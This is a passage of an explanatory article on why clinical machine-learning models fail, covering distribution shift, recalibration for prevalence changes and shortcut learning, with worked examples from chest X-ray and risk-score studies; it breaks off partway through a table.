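# How medical machine-learning systems fail: distribution shift, spurious correlation and patient safety

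## How clinical machine-learning models are built, tested and used

A clinical machine-learning model is a computer program that derives a rule from the records of past patients and applies it to new ones. It might compute the probability of a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, or the probability of sepsis from a night's blood results. By March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 medical devices that use artificial intelligence (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*). Clinical models often do worse in hospitals than in the studies that introduced them, usually without anyone attacking them. Much of the trouble comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Much of the rest comes from spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and a diagnosis that holds in some data but is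 not evidence of the disease itself. These failures can lead to missed diagnoses or unnecessary treatment.

The research deals mostly with three kinds of system. Image classifiers take an image, such as an X-ray or a retinal photograph, and give a probability for each finding. Risk scores use age, diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results from the health record to give the probability of an outcome such as death in hospital. Language models produce text. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drafts the radiologist's report for plain X-rays across a 12-hospital system. Most of the vocabulary of testing assumes that a system produces a number, as classifiers and risk scores do, so people testing a language model must first decide what counts as an error in its text.

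### From films to a trained model

A well-documented chest X-ray classifier illustrates the stages of this work. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) started from 224,316 films of 65,240 patients, all taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. The model is old, but commercial systems still go through the same stages.

To label each film for 14 findings, the team wrote a program that searched the summary paragraph of the radiologist's original report for set phrases. "Moderate bilateral effusions" made the film positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), "no evidence of" made it negative, and "cannot exclude pneumothorax" made it uncertain. The label therefore records what a radiologist wrote, which can differ considerably from what the patient had. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites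 an example in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest films for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52.

The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the average error on the past films is small. If the network gives an effusion probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p* when the film is labelled as having an effusion and −log(1 − *p*) when it is labelled as having none. For a film labelled with an effusion, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. For each batch of 16 films, the training program adds up the penalties over all the findings (in the simplest version it skips the uncertain labels) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total. The Stanford team went through the whole collection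 three times.

This training method has two consequences that matter for nearly all later failures. Because the penalty depends only on how well the probability matches the label, the program can learn to use any feature of the film that improves the match, even one unrelated to disease. And because the program minimises the average penalty, its predictions can be poor for a small group of patients without raising that average much.

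### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

Testing requires held-out cases, which played no part in training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, set out the usual split: one part of the data to fit the weights, a second to choose settings, and a third to measure performance at the end. (Machine-learning papers often call the second part the "validation set". In medicine, validation means testing the finished model, and readers regularly confuse the two.)

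Suppose a classifier for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) sorts 1,000 held-out patients into three risk levels. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With pneumothorax | Without pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2.5% | 800 | 20 | 780 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

If the hospital sets the alert at a predicted risk of 20% or more, the model flags the 200 patients in the top two rows. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the model does not flag, here 780 of 900, or 87%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 200, or 40%, so the other 60% of alerts are false. PPV changes with prevalence, the share of all patients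 who have the condition. Accuracy is a poor guide when so few patients have the condition, because a program that never flagged anyone would classify 900 patients correctly, compared with 860 for this model.

Unlike those figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table contains 90,000 such pairs. The patient with pneumothorax scores higher in 67,200 of them and ties in 19,600. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.86. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

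Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It is perfect in the table because the two match in every row. For example, 60 of the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 60% had a pneumothorax. Dividing every prediction by 100 would preserve the ranking, and therefore the AUROC of 0.86, but no patient's predicted risk would come near the alert threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about an ovarian cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. If its predictions were divided in this way, doctors following the model would advise even a woman at extreme risk against the more extensive operation. They add that no AUROC is high enough, by itself, to show that a model is useful.

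The Stanford classifier did well by this measure. Irvin and colleagues tested it on 500 held-out examinations, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference. Across the five findings they selected, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 for atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) to 0.97 for pleural effusion. On three of the five findings, the model outperformed each of three other radiologists, though not the three voting together. The comparison differed from ordinary practice because neither the model nor the radiologists had the patient's history or earlier films. The team also did not test whether the differences were larger than chance. In earlier work on the classifier, performance varied with how the team counted "uncertain" labels, which reflected hedged wording by radiologists. On the same 200 examinations, used for choosing settings, the AUROC for atelectasis was 0.86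 when these labels were counted as positive and 0.81 when they were counted as negative.

### Setting the alert and using it on a ward

The AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a ward has to pick one. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues treat this as a medical choice that depends on how bad each kind of error is. For the ovarian cancer model, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. In general, using a threshold *t* means accepting (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms per true one, or four at the 20% threshold in the table above. Clinicians from several countries put the ovarian threshold anywhere between 5% and 40%. The calculation assumes good calibration, because a 10% threshold means little if patients the model puts at 10% risk actually have a 30% risk.

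*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows what changing a threshold does in practice. The team, from a Munich university hospital and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, ran a chest X-ray system on a year of routine films. At the developer's default setting, its sensitivity for pneumothorax in inpatients was 76% and its specificity 90%. A much lower threshold raised sensitivity to 96% and cut specificity to 71%. Only about 25 patients in the sample of 200 had pneumothorax, so the gain in sensitivity amounted to roughly five more patients found, and it was not statistically significant. The increase in alerts is much better established, from 1,479 to 3,995 across 11,900 inpatient films.

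Many hospitals cannot choose the threshold because the vendor has already set it. The chest X-ray product in the 2026 evaluation *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* gives each finding a score from 1 to 100 and treats any score above 50 as positive. The hospital had no access to scores of 50 or below, so its researchers could count errors at the manufacturer's setting but could not check calibration or try another threshold.

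Before clinicians act on a model's output, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the model processes live patients' data but clinicians do not see the results. Huang and colleagues did this with their report-drafting system. They flagged any draft that described an unexpected pneumothorax needing urgent attention, which gave them a yes-or-no output to score. The system raised 78 flags across 97,651 X-rays, and the radiologist's final report confirmed a pneumothorax for 56 of those flags, a PPV of 72%. In a retrospective review of the reports, the team found 33 X-rays that met the criteria for an urgent flag and had led to a call to the clinical team. The system had flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 73%. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, compared with 24.5 minutes for radiologists' calls, so the system could alert clinicians much sooner. However, the sensitivity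 estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 33 cases.

### Held-out, external and local tests

A held-out test measures only how well a model performs on more patients from the same source. A random split puts the same scanners, ordering habits and report-writing styles in both the training and test cases. If the model has come to depend on one of these, that feature will also be present in the test cases and will raise the model's score.

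The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a random held-out set, the only result an ordinary held-out test would have given. It fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture films from patients similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, about chance, when they also matched the films on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order.

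External validation tests the finished model on patients from a place or period that did not supply its training data. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from two US institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, and two models each trained on a single institution's X-rays had no significant loss in performance there. Each of those models did worse on X-rays from the other's institution, so performance clearly dropped in three of the five comparisons. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, which shows that a network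 can detect features specific to a hospital's images.

Such drops are normal. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) found that 81% of 86 algorithms did at least somewhat worse on external data, and 24% did worse by 0.10 or more on a 0-to-1 scale. No feature of the studies predicted which algorithms would do worse. A summary score can also stay acceptable while a model's alerts stop working properly. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a smaller review, reports a median AUROC loss of only about 0.03. But in one of its six studies, a neck-fracture detector's specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed. That study was small and its case selection was open to bias, so the exact size of the fall is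 doubtful.

A model can perform worse on new data even when the data come from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution, the second running almost a year later than the first. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

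Local validation is narrower. The hospital that intends to use the model tests it on its own patients and systems. A good external result elsewhere is no substitute, because a model's average performance doesn't show how well it will work at a particular hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a risk score for death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77, but the range to expect in a new setting was 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths there could be anywhere from about a quarter of what the score predicted to nearly double.

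They recommend a local study before any model goes into use, which is sound advice but hard to follow for rare conditions. Their rule of thumb for external validation is at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. At the rate Huang and colleagues saw, collecting 100 cases of urgent, unexpected pneumothorax would take about 300,000 X-rays. A large hospital system can collect that many, but a small hospital would need years to do so.

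### Where failure can enter

Errors can enter at every stage, from taking the first image to using the model at the bedside, and only those in the last row of the table below require someone to intend harm. Guan and colleagues list deliberately crafted inputs alongside noisy and incomplete ones as data that a model cannot handle reliably.

| Point of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The data | A hospital buys new X-ray machines, and their images look different from the ones in the training set. |
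| The cue learned | A pneumothorax classifier responds to the chest drain that treats the condition. |
| The label | A radiologist's report leaves out a small pneumonia, and the film enters the training set as healthy. |
| The averaging of results | Sensitivity is 90% overall and 60% in a small group of patients, and the study reports only the first figure. |
| The use of the output | A doctor at the end of a night shift accepts a "normal" result for a film with a visible fracture. |
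| A deliberate attacker | Someone alters a scan slightly so that the classifier misses a tumour. |

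## Distribution shift in patients, equipment and practice

A hospital can replace its X-ray machines, start admitting different patients or adopt a new treatment without changing the prediction model it runs. Each of these is a distribution shift, but they harm predictions in different ways. A correction that repairs one kind of shift can make another worse, so the choice of correction should depend on which part of the data has changed.

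### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as the pixels of a film or a list of blood results. Let Y be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(X,Y) is the probability of meeting a patient with those inputs and that disease status. There are two ways to split it into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The bar means "given". A model estimates P(Y|X), the risk of disease in a patient with inputs X, and P(X) is how common those inputs are. In the other product, P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease, and P(X|Y) is how common those inputs are among patients with the disease, or among those without it.

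If P(X,Y) changes, at least one factor in each product must change too. In the standard types of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out these types for medicine.

In an input shift (covariate shift), P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a model trained mostly on younger adults starts receiving older ones, but a 75-year-old with a given set of results is as likely to have the disease as before. In a prevalence shift (label shift), P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, so the disease becomes rarer or more common but looks the same in those who have it. In a relation shift (concept shift), P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same, so patients with the same inputs now have a different risk of disease.

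A prevalence shift alters P(Y|X) too. When a disease becomes rarer, a given shadow on an X-ray is more likely to have another cause. But in this case a hospital can calculate the change in risk with a simple formula, using only the old and new prevalence.

A new scanner causes more trouble than new patients do, although both change the inputs. The same lung produces different pixels on the new scanner, so P(X|Y) changes, and a pattern that used to suggest disease may no longer do so. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators there notice that the inputs are distributed differently and try importance weighting, a standard remedy for input shift that gives extra weight to the training patients who most resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that would give different readings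 for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. Butler and colleagues argue that several factors usually change at once in real hospitals.

### Clinical causes

In the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) sort shifts by cause into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. These categories do not correspond one-to-one with the mathematical ones, so the table gives both the category and the effect on the data. The cases come from the supplement, except for the detail of the new sepsis criteria, which comes from Butler and colleagues.

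| Change | Category | Effect on the data | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New record software | Technology | Identical measurements enter the record differently | A model predicting death in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when its hospital switched from CareVue to MetaVision |
| New diagnosis codes | Technology | Recorded prevalence jumps | When US insurers' data moved from the ICD-9 codes to ICD-10, one in six diagnostic categories changed in prevalence by more than 20% |
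| New kind of clinic | Population and setting | Different patients, often with a different prevalence | A Chinese cataract system had an accuracy above 98% in its pilot and below 89% in a trial across several hospitals |
| New treatment | Population and setting | The same risk factors lead to fewer events | Cardiovascular risk predictions in England became miscalibrated, most likely because of statins |
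| New payment rules | Behaviour | Clinicians record a diagnosis more often | Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, almost overnight, after a change in US billing codes |
| New disease definition | Behaviour | The label means something else | The criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure |

A treatment causes a relation shift when the model doesn't receive it as an input. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a COVID-19 model trained on patients from before vaccination. Once most people had the vaccine, such a model would badly overestimate the risk of death, because it would still assign the old risk to the same scan.

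In the billing case, both the prevalence of recorded sepsis, P(Y), and the characteristics of patients given that label, P(X|Y), appear to have changed. Recorded deaths among sepsis patients fell over the same period, which suggests that clinicians had begun to record milder illness as sepsis.

### One model at two prevalences

Both columns describe a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, on the assumption that a pure prevalence shift changes neither. The columns differ only in how many of the 1,000 patients have the condition.

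| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

At 2% prevalence the hospital gets fewer alarms, but six out of seven are false. Staff could reasonably conclude that the model had broken, although it separates sick from healthy patients as well as before. Bringing the PPV back to 47% without losing any true alarms would require a specificity of about 98%.

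Falls of this size can happen when a model moves from a specialist clinic to a screening programme. Prevalence also varies with the season and with how researchers select their cases, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes in discussing early tumours of the gullet. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a study of 30 medical image classification tasks, found that after such shifts the predicted probabilities can be wrong, the old alert threshold may no longer be the best one, and the scores measured during development can misrepresent how the model performs in use.

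### Correcting a predicted risk

For a pure prevalence shift there is an exact correction, and it works on odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a risk of 30% has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Applying the two factorisations to patients with the condition and to patients without it, and dividing one result by the other, gives

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

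On the left are the odds that this patient has the disease. The first bracket, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the inputs are of sick patients than of healthy ones. The last bracket is the prevalence odds. A pure prevalence shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone and changes only the last bracket, so

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a model calibrated at 10% prevalence is now used where prevalence is 2%. The prevalence odds fall from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, a ratio of 0.184. A predicted risk of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 0.184 gives 0.079, which is a risk of about 7%.

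Without the correction, a ward that alerts at a predicted risk of 20% would be alerting at an actual risk of 4.4%. At that risk, it would accept about 22 false alarms for each true one, instead of the four it intended. The correction does not change the AUROC.

"Old prevalence" here means the prevalence that the scores reflect, which may differ from the rate at the hospital that supplied the data. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study of two German hospitals, describes models trained on five patients without the condition for every patient with it. One in six patients in the sepsis training set therefore had sepsis, while the true rate at one of the hospitals was 1.5%. The raw scores overestimated risk, as one would expect, and the developers had to recalibrate them.

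### When the correction is invalid

The derivation assumes that P(X|Y) has not changed. A new scanner breaks that assumption, and so does a change in how ill the patients are. Disease found by screening tends to be at an earlier stage than disease in patients referred by a doctor, and early disease is harder to see. People without the disease differ too, since those in a specialist clinic often have another illness that resembles it. Epidemiologists call the result a spectrum effect.

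*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If the change were 0.5 points, a drop in prevalence from 10% to 2% would raise the specificity in the worked example from 90% to 94%. If sensitivity stayed the same, the PPV would then be 21% instead of 14%, still far below the 47% at 10% prevalence. The simple calculation, which holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, therefore gets the direction right, but its exact result is unreliable when the kind of patient has changed.

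The correction can also make an accurate model worse. Suppose a score predicts heart attacks from age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a hospital with many elderly patients starts using it. Heart attacks are more common there, but the score already gives older patients a higher risk. Multiplying their predicted odds by the prevalence ratio would count their age twice.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, attributes the difference to whether the inputs are causes or effects of what the model predicts. Diagnostic models usually predict a disease from its effects, such as a cough or a shadow on a film. If the disease becomes rarer but still produces the same effects, P(X|Y) stays the same. The AUROC is then unchanged, because it does not depend on the proportion of patients who are sick, but the calibration goes wrong.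 Prognostic models usually predict an outcome from its causes, such as age. If the patients change but the causes still act in the same way, P(Y|X) stays the same. A well-calibrated model then remains well calibrated, but its AUROC changes with the spread of risks, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank than patients with very different risks.

Users of a prognostic model therefore need not worry about a change in AUROC, but they should worry about a marked change in calibration. For a diagnostic model, the reverse is true. Neither pattern holds if a third factor causes both the inputs and the outcome. In van Amsterdam's example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer only because smoking causes both.

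A proof supports the theory, but the data are limited. Van Amsterdam tested it on 1,170 external validations of 342 published cardiovascular models, and AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, too few for a firm comparison.

Still, the reasoning helps identify shifts that go beyond prevalence. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports that the share of infections that resisted every antibiotic fell from 76% in 2020–2023 to 38% in 2024, while its model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.59. A pure prevalence shift can't explain that drop in AUROC. The 2024 AUROC is based on only 60 cases and could lie anywhere from 0.47 to 0.70, and the earlier one came from cross-validation, which may have overstated the model's performance.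 Even so, the model had nearly lost the ability to rank patients, and adjusting the odds would not restore it.

### Differences between hospitals

The older evidence consists mostly of single comparisons. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for predicting rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC was 0.91 at the university hospital that developed it and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. The sepsis model sold by the records vendor Epic has also performed better at some hospitals than at others. Comparisons like these rarely show why performance dropped.

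In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied data shift using the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model took 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, and predicted every 24 hours whether the patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then compared groups of patients and hospitals to see where the data shifted and whether the model's performance worsened.

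Models trained at the five academic hospitals worked at the two community hospitals, but models trained at the community hospitals did not work as well at the academic ones. For patients aged 65 or older, AUROC fell by 0.05 when models trained at community hospitals were used at academic hospitals. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of PPV across all levels of sensitivity, fell by 0.26. That measure depends heavily on how common deaths are, so a difference in death rates may explain part of the fall.

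Subasri and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from the larger number of nursing-home patients in community hospitals and from differences between city and suburb. The amount of training data may also contribute, since the academic hospitals supplied more than twice as many admissions.

Some of the largest drops in performance followed changes in the tests doctors ordered. One hospital changed how often it ran two blood tests, BNP (mainly used for heart failure) and D-dimer (mainly used for blood clots). After these changes, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and after the BNP change it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. These are among the worst results from many subgroups, so chance has probably exaggerated them. But the pattern is worrying because doctors can start ordering a test less often without any new equipment or announced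 policy, so a hospital could easily miss the change.

A model can lose performance both when it moves to another hospital and as its training data ages, and the two losses can add up. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained models on records from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham and tested them at Duke, in North Carolina. It measured each loss against a model tested at Duke on data from its own training year, which separates the effect of age from the effect of the move. A model trained on a single year's data lost 11.5% of its performance within two years. Another method lost under 6% in two years but 24.8% over eight. The method that lost the least over eight years, under 2%, also had the poorest worst-case performance at the start, so slow decay is not enough to recommend a model.

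### Drift over the years

As time passes at one hospital, a model's predicted probabilities tend to become inaccurate before its ranking of patients does. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found 15 studies in which researchers tried to counter the effects of change over time. Calibration (the accuracy of the predicted probabilities) worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, while discrimination (the ability to rank patients, usually measured by AUROC) worsened in only 3 of 12.

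Those counts probably overstate how often calibration drifts, because the review included only studies that applied a remedy, and researchers are more likely to try a remedy where they expect a problem. All three studies with worse discrimination used data from a single centre, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The hospital's switch to new record software accounts for at least some of that loss. This fits the theory, because new software changes how the same patient appears in the data, which, unlike a change in prevalence, can change how a model ranks patients by risk.

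Guan and colleagues summarise other long studies. Seven models of acute kidney injury kept their ability to rank patients by risk for nine years, but their calibration drifted as the frequency of the injury and its relationship to the predictors changed. Models predicting death in hospital from 1.83 million Maryland discharge records remained effective for more than a year and then declined gradually.

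The study of two German hospitals shows how drift can affect the number of alerts staff receive. Researchers built separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. No AUROC changed significantly from year to year, but at one hospital the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had flagged every case, its PPV could not have exceeded 14% in 2018 or 10% in 2021. Alerts for the other two conditions also rose there, probably because patients' records had grown to include more observations, which gave the models more chances to trigger an alert. Records also grew longer at the second hospital, but alert rates stayed level.

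The pandemic's effects on models were just as uneven, so its dates are evidently a poor guide to whether a particular model is working properly. The German study found no surge in alerts during COVID-19, and at the hospital where alerts rose, the rise had started earlier. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, but not for the pandemic period as a whole. Yet the German researchers cite another hospital where alerts from a sepsis model more than doubled and staff had to shut the model down.

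A chronic lung disease model shows that the split between diagnosis and prognosis is only a rule of thumb. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* tested the model on more recent patients and on patients from other regions. The AUROC was 0.79 for the recent patients and 0.80 in London, but the model underestimated risk in both groups. On the usual log-odds scale, the errors mean that the true odds were about 1.3 times the predicted odds for recent patients and 1.6 times in London. A prognostic model should stay calibrated if only the mix of patients changes, so something else had probably changed too, perhaps treatment, recording or a risk factor missing from the inputs. The error was close to uniform across low and high risks, so multiplying everyone's predicted odds by a constant would remove most of it. That constant would have to come from observed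 outcomes at the new site, because the prevalence formula isn't justified here.

### Shifts that do little damage

Some models perform almost as well when their training data is years old. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained one model on each year of admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on ten-year-old data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on the previous year's data. The best, at 0.881, used data from 2013. The signs that someone is dying in intensive care evidently changed little in a decade, at least for ranking patients by risk. AUROC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities remained as accurate.

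A large change in how often the outcome occurs can also leave a model's performance nearly intact. *Interpretable machine-learning risk stratification at the time of diagnosis for 3-year mortality* used a US cancer registry to study men whose prostate cancer had already spread at diagnosis. Over 11 years of diagnoses, the share who died of the cancer within three years fell from 56% to 45%, while the AUROC for individual years stayed between 0.67 and 0.72. Calibration was close to ideal across the pooled years, although pooling can let overestimates in one year cancel underestimates in another.

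One reason a shift may do no harm is that the model barely uses the input that changed. Finlayson and colleagues warn about high-sensitivity troponin tests. Older versions of this blood test were positive almost only after a heart attack, while the newer ones can be positive in many conditions. But when two Toronto hospitals upgraded their troponin test, Subasri and colleagues detected no shift in the outputs of a model that predicts the risk of death. Troponin was one of 91 inputs and may have had little influence on the prediction. The same upgrade could make a model that diagnoses heart attacks unreliable.

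An input shift is also fairly harmless if the new patients resemble some of those in the training data. A model's average error is its error for each type of patient, weighted by how common that type is. If the model is accurate for both 50-year-olds and 80-year-olds, changing their proportions hardly matters. But if it learned from very few 80-year-olds and predicts badly for them, an ageing population will raise the average error even though P(Y|X) stays the same.

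The damage also depends on what the hospital does with the output. A radiology department that uses a model only to decide which films to read first can ignore a pure prevalence shift, because the shift leaves patients in the same order, but a department that sends an alert above a fixed probability has to account for it.

When a model alerts above a set threshold, the amount of drift a hospital can tolerate depends on how much weight it gives to a false alarm. The German researchers measured net benefit, which counts true alarms and subtracts false ones, weighted by the trade-off that the alert threshold implies. They found no significant change over the years, even at the hospital with the rising alerts. The threshold partly explains this. At that hospital, their sepsis model alerted at a risk of 2.7%, which treats one true alarm as worth about 36 false ones. On that scale, roughly five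 more false alarms per 100 patients reduce net benefit by only as much as losing 0.15 of a true alarm.

It is unclear whether nurses would accept that trade-off, since they would have 45% more sepsis alerts to deal with. The study comes largely from Dedalus, the company behind the models, and the researchers tested the alerts on past records, so nobody had to respond to them.

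## Spurious correlations and shortcut learning

How much a distribution shift harms a model depends partly on which features the model uses. A classifier that detects pneumonia from its effect on the lungs may keep working at another hospital, but one that recognises the ward where doctors treat pneumonia probably won't. Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a spurious correlation, such as the one between ward and disease, to make its predictions.

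Researchers also call shortcut learning the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's posture and expression.

### Why training rewards any predictive cue

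As described earlier, the training penalty takes no account of why a prediction matches its label. Pathak and colleagues express the consequence in symbols. Let x be the whole image, y the label, and z a part of the image that is not evidence of disease, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner. Suppose that in the training data

P(y|z) ≈ P(y|x)

A model that uses only the stamp then has close to the lowest possible average penalty. It makes many more errors at another hospital if the stamp and the disease are not correlated there.

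An invented example shows how strongly training can favor a shortcut. A hospital has chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray. Eighty of the 100 already have a drain when the X-ray is taken. Ten of the other 900 have one for another reason, such as fluid around the lung.

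| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| No drain | 20 | 890 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule "drain means collapsed lung" is right for 970 of the 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 97%. Its sensitivity is 80%, its PPV 89% and its AUROC 0.89. But it misses all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who most need a diagnosis.

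Training would favour this rule over a reasonably accurate classifier based on the appearance of the lungs. Giving every patient the same 10% risk produces an average penalty of 0.33. The three-level pneumothorax classifier described earlier, which had the same prevalence and an AUROC of 0.86, would lower the penalty to 0.21. The drain rule, which predicts 89% for patients with a drain and 2% for those without, lowers it to 0.13.

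The 20 untreated patients account for about 60% of the remaining penalty, so training still gives the network some incentive to recognize a collapsed lung. But the network can learn this from only 2% of the films, and the edge of a collapsed lung can be much fainter than a tube. Zech and colleagues add that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which can erase subtle signs and make a network rely more on other cues.

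A real network would probably combine the drain with signs in the lung, but it can still harm untreated patients. In the table, 20% of patients with a collapsed lung have no drain, compared with 98.9% of the others. If the drain and the lung signs are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, the absence of a drain multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 0.20/0.989, or about 0.2. If the lung signs alone put a patient's risk at 30%, the absence of a drain lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.087 and the predicted risk to 8%, below an alert threshold of 20%.

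A risk of 8% is correct for the hospital's own mix of treated and untreated patients. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the absence of a drain gives no information about risk, which is still 30%. Zech and colleagues warn of this failure because drains appear in many of the pneumothorax films in the National Institutes of Health (NIH) public X-ray collection.

### Pneumonia, skin markings and COVID-19

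The 2018 pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues includes a controlled experiment on shortcut learning. Their two training hospitals had pneumonia rates of 34.2% of films at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labelling program also counted films where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

Ranking the combined films from Mount Sinai and the NIH by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on the combined films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Recognising the hospital helps to rank films from both hospitals together, but not films from only one.

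To test whether the network was using this difference, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on new films from both hospitals | AUROC on films from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
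| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
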